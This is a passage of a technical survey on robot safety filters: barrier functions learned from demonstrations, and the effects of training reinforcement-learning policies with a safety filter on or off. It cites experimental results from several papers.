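The third condition is by far the most demanding. The limit of 0.6 applies to the whole left-hand side of the inequality, which includes the gradient of h and the dynamics, so h must be very smooth.

The limits can also conflict with each other. Between the demonstrated states and the layer, h has to fall from 0.1 to −0.3, which takes at least about 0.067 units of distance if h can change by at most 6 per unit. Robey and colleagues therefore drop the first condition for demonstrated states too close to the layer, which makes the learned safe set smaller than the demonstrated region.

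In the example, the expert moved in circles around the origin. The learned safe set was a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of about 0.4, although the true safe set also includes the area the ring encloses and extends far beyond the ring. When the system started outside the ring, the learned filter steered it in, even from places the theorem does not cover.

The hole in the middle is unnecessary if the system can reach an unsafe state only by crossing the ring. Robey and colleagues let the designer omit the negative samples there, because the barrier will stop the system on its way out.

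If all the conditions hold, h is a valid barrier function throughout the demonstrated region. For exact dynamics and continuous control, this is a hard guarantee learned from safe data alone. However, the number of samples needed grows as (r/ε)ᵈ, where r is the width of the region and d is the number of state variables. With ten points per axis, two variables need 100 samples and six need a million. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of samples by 4 for two variables and by 64 for six. The demonstrations reduce the number somewhat, because only the region they cover needs samples.

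The Lipschitz constants are another obstacle. In the planar example, Robey and colleagues estimated them from the slopes at the sample points, but the theorem needs the steepest slope anywhere between the points. Computing the constant exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Upper bounds on the network's constant exist, but the third condition also needs a bound for its gradient, and the only general method they knew was to estimate it from samples. When training a neural network, they also replace the strict conditions with penalties, so someone has to check afterwards whether the conditions hold.

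### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Filling a layer with samples is impractical when the state comes from images. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, look for negative examples in the places where an unusual action would lead. Their method also learns the latent state and its dynamics, so it needs only recorded images and actions. It creates the negative examples in three steps:

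1. A cloned policy estimates how likely the demonstrators are to take each action in each state.
2. At a demonstrated state, the method draws random actions and keeps those that the cloned policy considers unlikely.
3. The dynamics model predicts where each of these actions would lead after one time step, and the method labels that state unsafe.

A network then learns a barrier that is positive on the demonstrated states and negative on the generated ones, and that satisfies the barrier inequality under the recorded actions. Looking only one step ahead keeps the negative examples close to the data, where they are most useful for locating the boundary.

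"Unlikely" is a rough substitute for "unsafe". If the cart's demonstrators always brake at about 1 m/s², speeding up towards the wall is unlikely, but so is braking at 2 m/s². The method may label the result of either action unsafe, although braking harder leaves more room between the cart and the wall.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated tasks with controllers that ignored safety. In the first, a round robot headed straight for its goal in a room with an obstacle in the middle. Trained on 5,000 short recordings of random but safe movement, the filter reduced the share of time the robot spent in a collision or outside the room from 46.72 to 0.28 per cent. In the second, a car with a forward-facing camera had to get around a square corridor, but its controller always drove straight ahead. With 450 recordings of a person driving as training data, the filter reduced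 the share of time in collision from 81.00 to 1.56 per cent.

They also tried a simpler filter that rejects any action the cloned policy considers unlikely. At its strictest setting, the collision figures were 2.48 and 8.78 per cent, and the filter changed the controllers' actions 1.7 and 2.7 times as much as the barrier did. A series of actions that each look ordinary can still take the system out of the familiar region, which the barrier inequality is meant to prevent.

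However, Castañeda and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee that the system stays in familiar states, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at separate points. They do not use Lipschitz bounds to extend the conditions to the states between those points.

### Planning a way back to earlier success

A barrier keeps the system inside the demonstrated region, which is a problem if the demonstrations are slow or clumsy. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) lets the robot leave the region as long as it has a plan for getting back. The demonstrations show the robot how to complete the task, but SAVED does not infer the constraint from them, so the user has to provide a test for whether a state violates it.

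SAVED keeps a record of all states from which the robot has completed the task, starting with the demonstrations. A new state counts as familiar if it lies within a chosen distance of a recorded one. At each time step, the method samples many action sequences and simulates each one several times with an ensemble of five learned dynamics models. It discards a sequence if

- more than a permitted share of its simulations violate the constraint, or
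- any simulation ends in an unfamiliar state.

The robot carries out the first action of the best remaining sequence, then plans again. A second ensemble estimates how many more steps the task will take from the end of each plan, because the cost function shows only whether the robot has reached its goal. After each success, the robot adds the new states to the record.

This resembles a predictive safety filter whose terminal set comes from experience. Suppose the demonstrators drive the cart at 1 m/s and stop before the wall, and the planner looks one second ahead. The cart can slow by 2 m/s in that time, so the planner can let it reach about 3 m/s and still return to the demonstrated speed. If the run succeeds, its states are added to the recorded ones, including 3 m/s at those positions, and later runs can be faster still. Unlike the terminal set of a true safety filter, the recorded states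 come with no controller proven to keep the system safe.

In four simulated navigation tasks, SAVED never violated the constraint. Without the requirement to return to familiar states, it completed the tasks much less often, especially when there were obstacles.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also trained SAVED on a real da Vinci surgical robot, which had to wrap a thread around an instrument to tie a knot. The constraint required the robot's arm to stay within 1 cm of the demonstrated paths. During the first 50 attempts, which took about an hour, the robot succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for the competing methods, though it occasionally violated the constraint. After training, it tied the knot in 20 out of 20 trials and needed about 22 steps for the learned part of the motion, compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

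The violations are unsurprising, because the planner in this experiment accepted action sequences that violated the constraint in up to 20 per cent of simulations. Twenty successes in a row are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave safety guarantees to future work.

### The price of missing labels

Yang and Sibai compared barriers learned from safe-only data with one learned from the true safety labels. Their own method gets its labels from inverse constraint learning, and it also needs the system's dynamics and a reference controller that pursues the task but ignores safety. Comparing the expert with this controller distinguishes the states that the expert avoided from those that were simply not on its route.

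The two competing methods, the in-distribution barrier and ROCBF, lack this information. ROCBF is a follow-up to the method of Robey and colleagues that treats the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe, so it does not need to sample a layer. The table shows results for an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a simulated quadrotor with six. The quadrotor had to right itself and reach a goal without hitting the ground. Each cell gives the share of runs with a collision or other failure, then the share that reached the goal.

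| Barrier | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution barrier | 2.8%; 97.2% | 65.7%; 2.8% |
| ROCBF | 5.0%; 95.0% | 75.0%; 0% |
| Yang and Sibai's method | 0.2%; 99.8% | 17.1%; 77.2% |
| Trained on true labels | 0.6%; 99.4% | 1.5%; 98.0% |

On the pendulum, the inferred labels worked as well as the true ones. On a Dubins car, Yang and Sibai's method had collisions in 1.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for true labels and 69.3 per cent for ROCBF. The gap between inferred and true labels was much larger on the quadrotor, partly because Yang and Sibai saved time by training the barrier only at the end and using a coarse search over actions in the earlier rounds. Without this shortcut, training took about 25 per cent longer and the collision rate fell from 17.1 to 9.3 per cent, which is still six times the rate with true labels.

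The pendulum data also show how the other two methods mislabel states. ROCBF misidentified some states near the goal as the edge of the data and labeled them unsafe. The in-distribution method put unsafe labels on states right next to safe ones, because in densely recorded regions an unusual action often leads to a state in another demonstration. Yang and Sibai expect this problem to matter less in the many-variable systems the method was designed for.

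The performance of their own method depended heavily on the threshold that separates safe from unsafe scores, and they recommend trying several values on validation data. To pick the value with the fewest collisions, a designer must know what counts as a collision, which safe-only demonstrations do not show.

### Limiting the value of unfamiliar states

A policy can also become more cautious through its value estimates. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) does this with an algorithm called SafeQIL. The agent knows the task's reward but not the constraint, and it receives no signal when it violates the constraint.

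SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent learns mainly from the normal reward in familiar states and mainly from log φ(s) in unfamiliar ones, which is about −0.7 for φ = 0.5 and −4.6 for φ = 0.01. For an unfamiliar state, the algorithm also looks up a similar demonstrated state and uses its estimated value as a cap on the values of actions. If the cap is 9 and the agent values an action at 12, training adds a penalty of (12 − 9)² = 9, but there is no penalty if the agent values the action at 7.

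An action that leads back to familiar states has a higher value than one that leads further away, because the agent earns normal rewards again once it returns. The agent can therefore learn to recover, which plain imitation does not teach. But it learns this by exploring, and nothing prevents it from violating constraints while it explores.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety Gymnasium tasks. The table compares SafeQIL with SAC, which ignores the constraint, and with VICRL, which infers an explicit constraint. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

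| Task | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 27.5; 49 | 21.9; 63 | 5.3; 34 | 11.4; 0 |
| Point Circle | 58.8; 392 | 26.3; 5 | 27.1; 29 | 24.3; 0 |
| Car Button | 19.5; 299 | −14.1; 35 | −3.8; 70 | 14.1; 0 |
| Car Push | 1.5; 245 | −9.1; 56 | −0.6; 57 | 7.5; 0 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30 to 92 per cent lower than SAC's, but it stayed well above zero. On three of the four tasks, the people earned more reward than SafeQIL without incurring any cost. The cap makes unfamiliar states less attractive but doesn't forbid them, so the agent can still enter a hazard if the reward is large enough.

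### Learning without recorded actions

Recordings of a person or another robot often show states but not the actions behind them. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn a barrier from such recordings. They start from adversarial imitation, in which one network learns to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for behavior that this network mistakes for the expert's. Their change is to make the network score each step from s to s′ by the barrier condition:

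q(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s))

With α(h) = 0.5h, a step that lowers h from 1 to 0.7 scores +0.2, while one that lowers it from 1 to 0.4 scores −0.1. This rewards the learner for slowing its approach to the boundary of the learned safe set.

Training treats all the expert's states as safe and all the learner's states as unsafe. The second assumption becomes less accurate as the learner improves, because its states increasingly resemble the expert's. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier can also suppress safe behavior if the expert demonstrates only a few of the possible strategies.

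Small robots were trained in a simulator with randomly placed obstacles and then tested on real courses with new obstacle positions. A version that planned ahead using the barrier had no collisions in 20 trials and reached the goal in 13. The same planner without the barrier condition collided in 6 trials and never reached the goal. A version with a trained policy instead of a planner also had no collisions, but it reached the goal only once.

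The learner also got information about danger from unlabelled collisions in its data, recorded when the robots ran into obstacles in the simulator during training. The expert's demonstrations alone would not have shown what happens at an obstacle.

### Keeping a visual policy where it works

Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, use the demonstrations to find where a trained policy is reliable. The policy steers a robot arm using camera images. Their safe set contains the arm positions where the camera can see the goal and the policy's image encoder produces features similar to those in the demonstrations.

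The method maps this set by varying the demonstrated arm positions slightly and using a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene to render what the camera would see from each one. During use, a recovery controller makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the arm in the set. The controller needs no detailed model of the dynamics, because the method assumes that the arm can move in any direction at any time. This assumption does not hold for the cart, which cannot reverse its motion instantly.

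On a real robot arm that sorted candy, one policy succeeded in about 60 per cent of runs without the recovery controller and about 86 per cent with it. When the researchers changed the starting position, disturbed the arm and added unfamiliar objects, the policy succeeded in 42 per cent of runs without the controller and 84 per cent with it.

Ahmed and colleagues call their result an execution guarantee, but it differs from a hard state constraint. The safe set contains states where the policy should perform as well as it can, and the policy still failed in roughly one run in seven. The set can also include dangerous states. The arm passes the visual test if it can see and recognize the goal, even when its elbow is about to hit a shelf.

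### What recorded failures add

All these methods rely on guesses about which unfamiliar states are dangerous. Wang and colleagues argue that recordings of failures should supply some of this information. These recordings need careful handling because a policy should not copy the actions that led to a crash.

One method uses offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recordings. A value network learns from both successful runs and collisions, so it assigns low values to situations that lead to a crash. The policy copies actions only from the successful runs, giving more weight to those that the value network rates highly. The weight is e^A, where A is the action's advantage, so an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one, and an action with an advantage of −1 about 0.37 times as much.

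A tenth of the 200,000 training samples came from runs that ended in a collision. Wang and colleagues limited these samples to 1.5 per cent of each batch for the value network to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. The table shows the share of simulated runs with a collision, across three rooms and in the hardest one.

| Method | All rooms | Hardest room |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, successful runs only | 13.1% | 30.7% |
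| Offline learning, successful runs only | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Offline learning, all runs treated alike | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Offline learning, collisions used only for values | 10.9% | 25.3% |

Adding the collisions without restricting how they were used made the policy worse than cloning. Using them only to learn values gave the best result, but this beat learning from successes alone by just 1.4 percentage points, less than the variation between trials. This is weak evidence that failure data are necessary.

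Seo and colleagues' latent safety filter also failed more often when it learned only from successful runs. With true safety labels, the quadrotor collided far less often than Yang and Sibai achieved without them.

The failures can be recorded in a simulator instead of on a real machine. Wang and colleagues did this, and the resulting policy steered a wheeled robot and a four-legged robot through real obstacle courses without a collision.

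## Should a policy be trained with its safety filter switched on?

The simplest way to use a safety filter is to train the policy without it and switch it on afterwards. The policy may then keep proposing actions that the filter must correct, and the corrections can take the machine to states that were rare in training. A designer can instead keep the filter on during training, either as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. The evidence so far mostly favors training with the filter on and leaving it on in use, although each correction hides information from the learner.

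### What a correction hides

At p = 5 and v = 4, the cart's barrier filter with κ = 1 allows accelerations from −2 to −1.5 m/s². It changes proposals of −1, 0 and +1 m/s² to −1.5. The cart then moves the same way and earns the same reward in all three cases, so the data don't show that −1 was closer to an allowed action than +1.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing. Projection means replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, as a barrier filter's quadratic program does. When an action has several variables, projection removes only part of the information. Suppose a robot may approach an obstacle at no more than 0.2 m/s. If it proposes a forward speed of 0.8 or 0.5 m/s and a sideways speed of 0.3 m/s, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.2 m/s in both cases and doesn't change the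 sideways speed. The robot can still learn which sideways speed is best, but it learns nothing about its forward speed.

Markgraf and colleagues study actor-critic algorithms, in which one network, the critic, estimates the long-run reward Q of each action. Training then changes the policy in the direction that raises this estimate. Let Φ(s, a) be the filter's output for a proposal a = π(s), and let θ be the policy's parameters. For a policy without randomness, the update is the average of one of these products:

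- filter in the environment: ∇_θ π(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a)
- filter in the policy: ∇_θ π(s) · ∇ₐΦ(s, a) · ∇_b Q(s, b), where b = Φ(s, a)

With the filter in the environment, the critic estimates the value of proposed actions. All the cart's proposals above −1.5 have the same result, so an exact critic has zero slope there. With the filter in the policy, the critic estimates the value of corrected actions only, but the chain rule multiplies its slope by ∇ₐΦ, which measures how much the corrected action changes with the proposal. For the cart, this factor is 1 below −1.5 and 0 above it, so the product is also zero above −1.5.

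Suppose the cart should stop at 9.5 m to pick up a load. Braking steadily at about 1.78 m/s² would achieve this, and the filter allows it. But if the policy proposes 0, the filter brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the gradient is zero, so training does not correct the proposal.

A learned critic is rarely exactly flat, and its errors can create a slope that happens to help. But the factor ∇ₐΦ comes from the filter's equations, so it is zero every time. Markgraf and colleagues therefore conclude that action aliasing does more harm when the filter is part of the policy.

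A policy that chooses actions at random sometimes proposes a safe one and can learn from the result. If the cart's proposals follow a bell curve around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16 per cent of them are safe. If the curve is centered on 0, only about 0.1 per cent are. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both placements of the filter produce identical updates for a common class of algorithms that train such policies, in which the critic rates states instead of actions. They also prove that the best achievable reward is the same with either placement, whatever the algorithm, because moving the filter from the environment into the policy doesn't change what the machine does.

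### Restoring the lost signal

When the filter is in the environment, designers often subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction:

w · |a − Φ(s, a)|²

With w = 1, the penalty is 2.25 when the cart proposes 0 and 0.25 when it proposes −1, so the critic's estimate again varies with the proposed action. The estimate also includes the effect of future corrections. However, the penalty changes the objective, and a policy may give up reward to avoid triggering the filter.

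When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not solve the problem, because the factor ∇ₐΦ still removes part of the gradient. Some researchers instead add the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss. This term depends only on the current step and vanishes once the proposal is safe, so it can move the cart's proposal to −1.5 but no further toward −1.78. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to estimate all future penalties. This critic's gradient doesn't pass through the filter, so it can move proposals further inside the safe set.

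They compared these remedies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a point-shaped robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each method had seven training runs. The table shows the average return for TD3, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy. Values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table gives the best result from four values of w.

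| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With added loss | With second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter worked better in the environment than in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the difference was small. With a remedy, placing the filter in the policy gave the best average on three tasks, although choosing the best of four weights favors the remedies. Training with the filter in the policy also took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long, because it required differentiating through the filter.

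The reward penalty can worsen performance if its weight is too large. On the pendulum, w = 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5, even though the final policy never triggered the filter. Random actions don't always solve the problem either. A2C, an algorithm that uses random actions, had a return of −177 on the pendulum without a remedy and between −7 and −8 with the added loss.

### What does a perfect filter cost?

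Even an ideal learner would lose reward if the filter blocked the best safe policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this cannot happen with a perfect filter. Let A_safe(s) contain every action that is certain to keep the system in the largest safe set. A perfect filter φ has two properties for every state s in that set:

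- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposal a;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with any safe one. The grid cart's shield is perfect if its model is correct. The barrier filter with κ = 1 is imperfect because it also changes some safe actions. At p = 5 and v = 4, for example, the cart could safely brake at 1.2 m/s² for half a second, but the filter makes it brake at 1.5 m/s².

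The theorem assumes that every run starts in the largest safe set, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes during training. Suppose a policy trained with a perfect filter achieves a reward within ε of the highest possible with that filter. If the same filter stays on after training, the policy's reward is also within ε of the best safe policy's.

The proof compares two Bellman equations. The first describes the best an agent can do behind the filter, and the second the best it can do using only safe actions:

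V(s) = max over all a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)]}

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of {r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]}

In the first equation, the next state s′ results from the filtered action. As a ranges over all proposals, φ(s, a) takes exactly the values in A_safe(s), because the filter's output is always safe and safe proposals pass unchanged. The two maxima are therefore equal. Discounting makes each equation a contraction with a single solution, so both have the same V.

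Oh and colleagues also show that every policy tried during training stays safe. An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems also converges behind the filter, provided that its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular neural network will find the best policy. For example, the cart that keeps proposing 0 doesn't learn to take the best action, even though its filter allows that action.

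If the filter is conservative, some safe proposals no longer pass, and φ may not reach all of A_safe(s). Training is still safe, but the best policy behind the filter may be worse than the best safe policy. For example, a grid cart that starts at rest 6 cells from the wall can reach distance 0 in four steps, at speeds 1, 2, 2 and 1, and still stop in time. Behind a predictive filter that plans only two steps ahead, the cart never exceeds speed 1 and needs six steps, however long the policy is trained. A conservative filter doesn't make the best achievable policy worse, however, if the best safe policy never uses the actions the filter forbids.

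An inaccurate filter sometimes outputs an unsafe action, so the proof of safe training fails. The system can also reach states with no safe action, where the definition of a perfect filter doesn't apply. The first maximum now includes unsafe actions, and training may lead the policy to prefer them if they earn more reward. Suppose a filter overestimates the cart's braking power and the cart earns reward for speed. The policy can then learn to drive at full speed into the strip of states that the filter wrongly classifies as safe, unless the reward lost in crashes outweighs the gain.

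Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks. One used a learned safety value function. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car came almost to a stop without a violation. The car had no violations with the simulating filter in any of the five training runs on either task. It had some with the learned value function, though fewer than with CPO or an unfiltered algorithm.

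Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the comparison methods. The simulating filter had an exact model because the simulator was also the environment. Training the fallback policy took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 and 150,000 for the two tasks. The violation counts don't include those 2 million steps.

### A touchdown game between robots

Another agent makes the problem harder because it can exploit a policy's weaknesses. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to two-player games. It proves that if both players train behind perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, neither can do better by switching to another safe policy. If one could, it would also gain by making the same switch behind its filter, which leaves safe actions unchanged, so the players would not have been at an equilibrium. The result doesn't cover opponents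 that may take unsafe actions.

The S2C method has two stages. The first trains a safety filter by pitting a fallback policy against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. The second trains policies to win the game with both players' filters on, and the same filter stays on when the robot is deployed. In about a third of the simulated games, the opponent is an earlier version of a policy, which keeps the robot from specializing against a single style of play.

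In the simulated game, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a field measuring 5.2 by 3 metres. The first to reach the other's line wins, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues compared S2C with eight other methods. Four trained without a filter. One of these ended each run at the first violation, another subtracted a penalty, and the other two were CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The remaining four methods were the same policies with S2C's filter switched on only after training. Each pair of methods played 3,900 games.

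S2C won 76.5 per cent of its games and avoided violations in 90 per cent. In a second version of the game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends, it won 77.5 per cent and avoided violations in 87.9 per cent. The table shows the other methods' win rates, followed by the share of games without a violation.

| Training method | First game, no filter | First game, filter added in use | Attack and defense, no filter | Attack and defense, filter added in use |
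|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the run | 56%; 84% | 51%; 88% | 68%; 70% | 46%; 69% |
| Reward penalty | 53%; 76% | 54%; 89% | 51%; 69% | 42%; 77% |
| CPO | 38%; 65% | 41%; 84% | 22%; 47% | 31%; 71% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37%; 69% | 45%; 92% | 63%; 68% | 50%; 76% |

Adding the filter after training made all four policies safer in the first game, but none won nearly as often as S2C. In the attack-and-defense game, it lowered the win rates of three policies, and the one trained by ending the run became no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play. This comparison is good evidence for training with the filter on, because S2C and the other policies used the same filter after training.

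In the first game, S2C's strongest opponent won 11 percentage points more of their games than it lost. For the other methods, this margin was between 54 and 75 points. The opponents came only from the nine methods in the study, and one trained to beat S2C might do better. S2C also committed a violation in one game in ten, so its filter was far from perfect. Wu and colleagues leave open the theory of imperfect filters in games.

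They then tested S2C and the four unfiltered policies on a real robot against a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. As attacker, S2C scored in seven trials and avoided violations in eight. As defender, it held the line in seven and avoided violations in nine. The next-best policy, trained by ending the run, scored in five and held the line in six. Ten trials are too few to establish such a small difference. They also didn't test the policies with an added filter on the robot, so the results can't show whether S2C's advantage came from having a filter or from training with one.

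### Removing the filter after training

Some designers want the benefits of a filter during training without running it afterwards. A humanoid robot has limited computing power, and noisy sensors can give a filter the wrong position. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the robot with a barrier filter and then removes it. During training, the robot also loses reward if the action it proposes violates the barrier condition or differs from the filtered action. Without this penalty, it might keep proposing unsafe actions, like an agent behind a post-posed shield.

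They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter on in use | Filter off in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter off, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy with no safety training. The penalty accounts for most of the safety that remained without the filter. Training with both measures was only 0.8 percentage points better than training with the penalty alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, the gap grew to 4.1 points. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

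Yang and colleagues then tried the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs with 30 cm steps. A policy trained without the barrier filter and penalty caught its feet on those steps and stumbled. They do not report the number of trials or a failure rate for the real robot.

Their theorem concerns the filter during training. It shows that a filter designed for continuous time also works in a simulator with short time steps, up to an error that disappears as the steps get shorter:

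h after k steps ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ · h at the start − μ/(αΔt)

Here Δt is the length of a step, α sets how fast h may fall, and μ is the largest error from treating h as linear during a step. The proof assumes that the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity and that every action satisfies the barrier condition. Nothing enforces that condition once the filter is removed, so the humanoid's safety in use has been shown only by experiment. A policy whose structure rules out unsafe actions, by contrast, keeps its guarantee as long as its assumptions hold.

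### When the policy learned from demonstrations

People usually record demonstrations without a safety filter, so when a policy cloned from them runs with one, the filter's corrections can push the robot into states that no demonstration contains. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a robot arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into its workspace. Without a filter, the arm completed the task in 77 per cent of 30 runs but broke the safety rules in all of them. With a barrier filter, it completed the task in only 43 per cent, because the filter often pushed it off its path and the policy couldn't recover.

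Their own filter never changes the path. It turns the policy's next few actions into a trajectory and checks whether the arm could still stop before any possible contact with the person. If not, the arm slows down or stops on that trajectory. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still resemble its training data when the arm moves more slowly. With this filter, the arm completed 80 per cent of the sorting runs without a recorded violation. The method works well when a person moves out of the way, but an obstacle that stays on the path would stop the robot permanently.

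To get around such an obstacle, the robot has to leave its usual path. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to prepare policies for this. The policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer, the researchers placed an obstacle on the direct path and used a barrier filter to steer the arm around it.

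They trained two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task. Of these, 50 always showed the ordinary movement. The other 150 showed either more of that movement, varied paths with no obstacle, or several ways around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

| Additional demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
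|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Ways around an obstacle, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision in these tests, but with ordinary demonstrations the robot usually failed to finish the task. Demonstrations of varied paths helped, even though they contained no obstacles, because they showed the robot how to finish from places where the filter's corrections might take it. In the sponge task, π0.5 still succeeded in 50 per cent of runs with 50 varied demonstrations instead of 150. Varied demonstrations of one task also helped with another. When π0.5 learned several ways around an obstacle for the sponge task but only the ordinary movement for the drawer task, it closed the drawer safely in 65 per cent of runs, compared with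 5 per cent when all the demonstrations were ordinary.

Huang and colleagues also prove that additional demonstrations bring the training data closer to the states the robot will meet in use, provided the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the ordinary ones are. A designer can't check this condition in advance, because those states depend on the policy, the filter and the surroundings. The proof doesn't show that the policy will succeed in those states.

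The robot still needed the filter after training on varied demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80 per cent of runs after training on varied paths and in 65 per cent after training on ways around an obstacle. Under conditions that differed from the training data, these figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent, whereas with the filter on the robot had no collisions.
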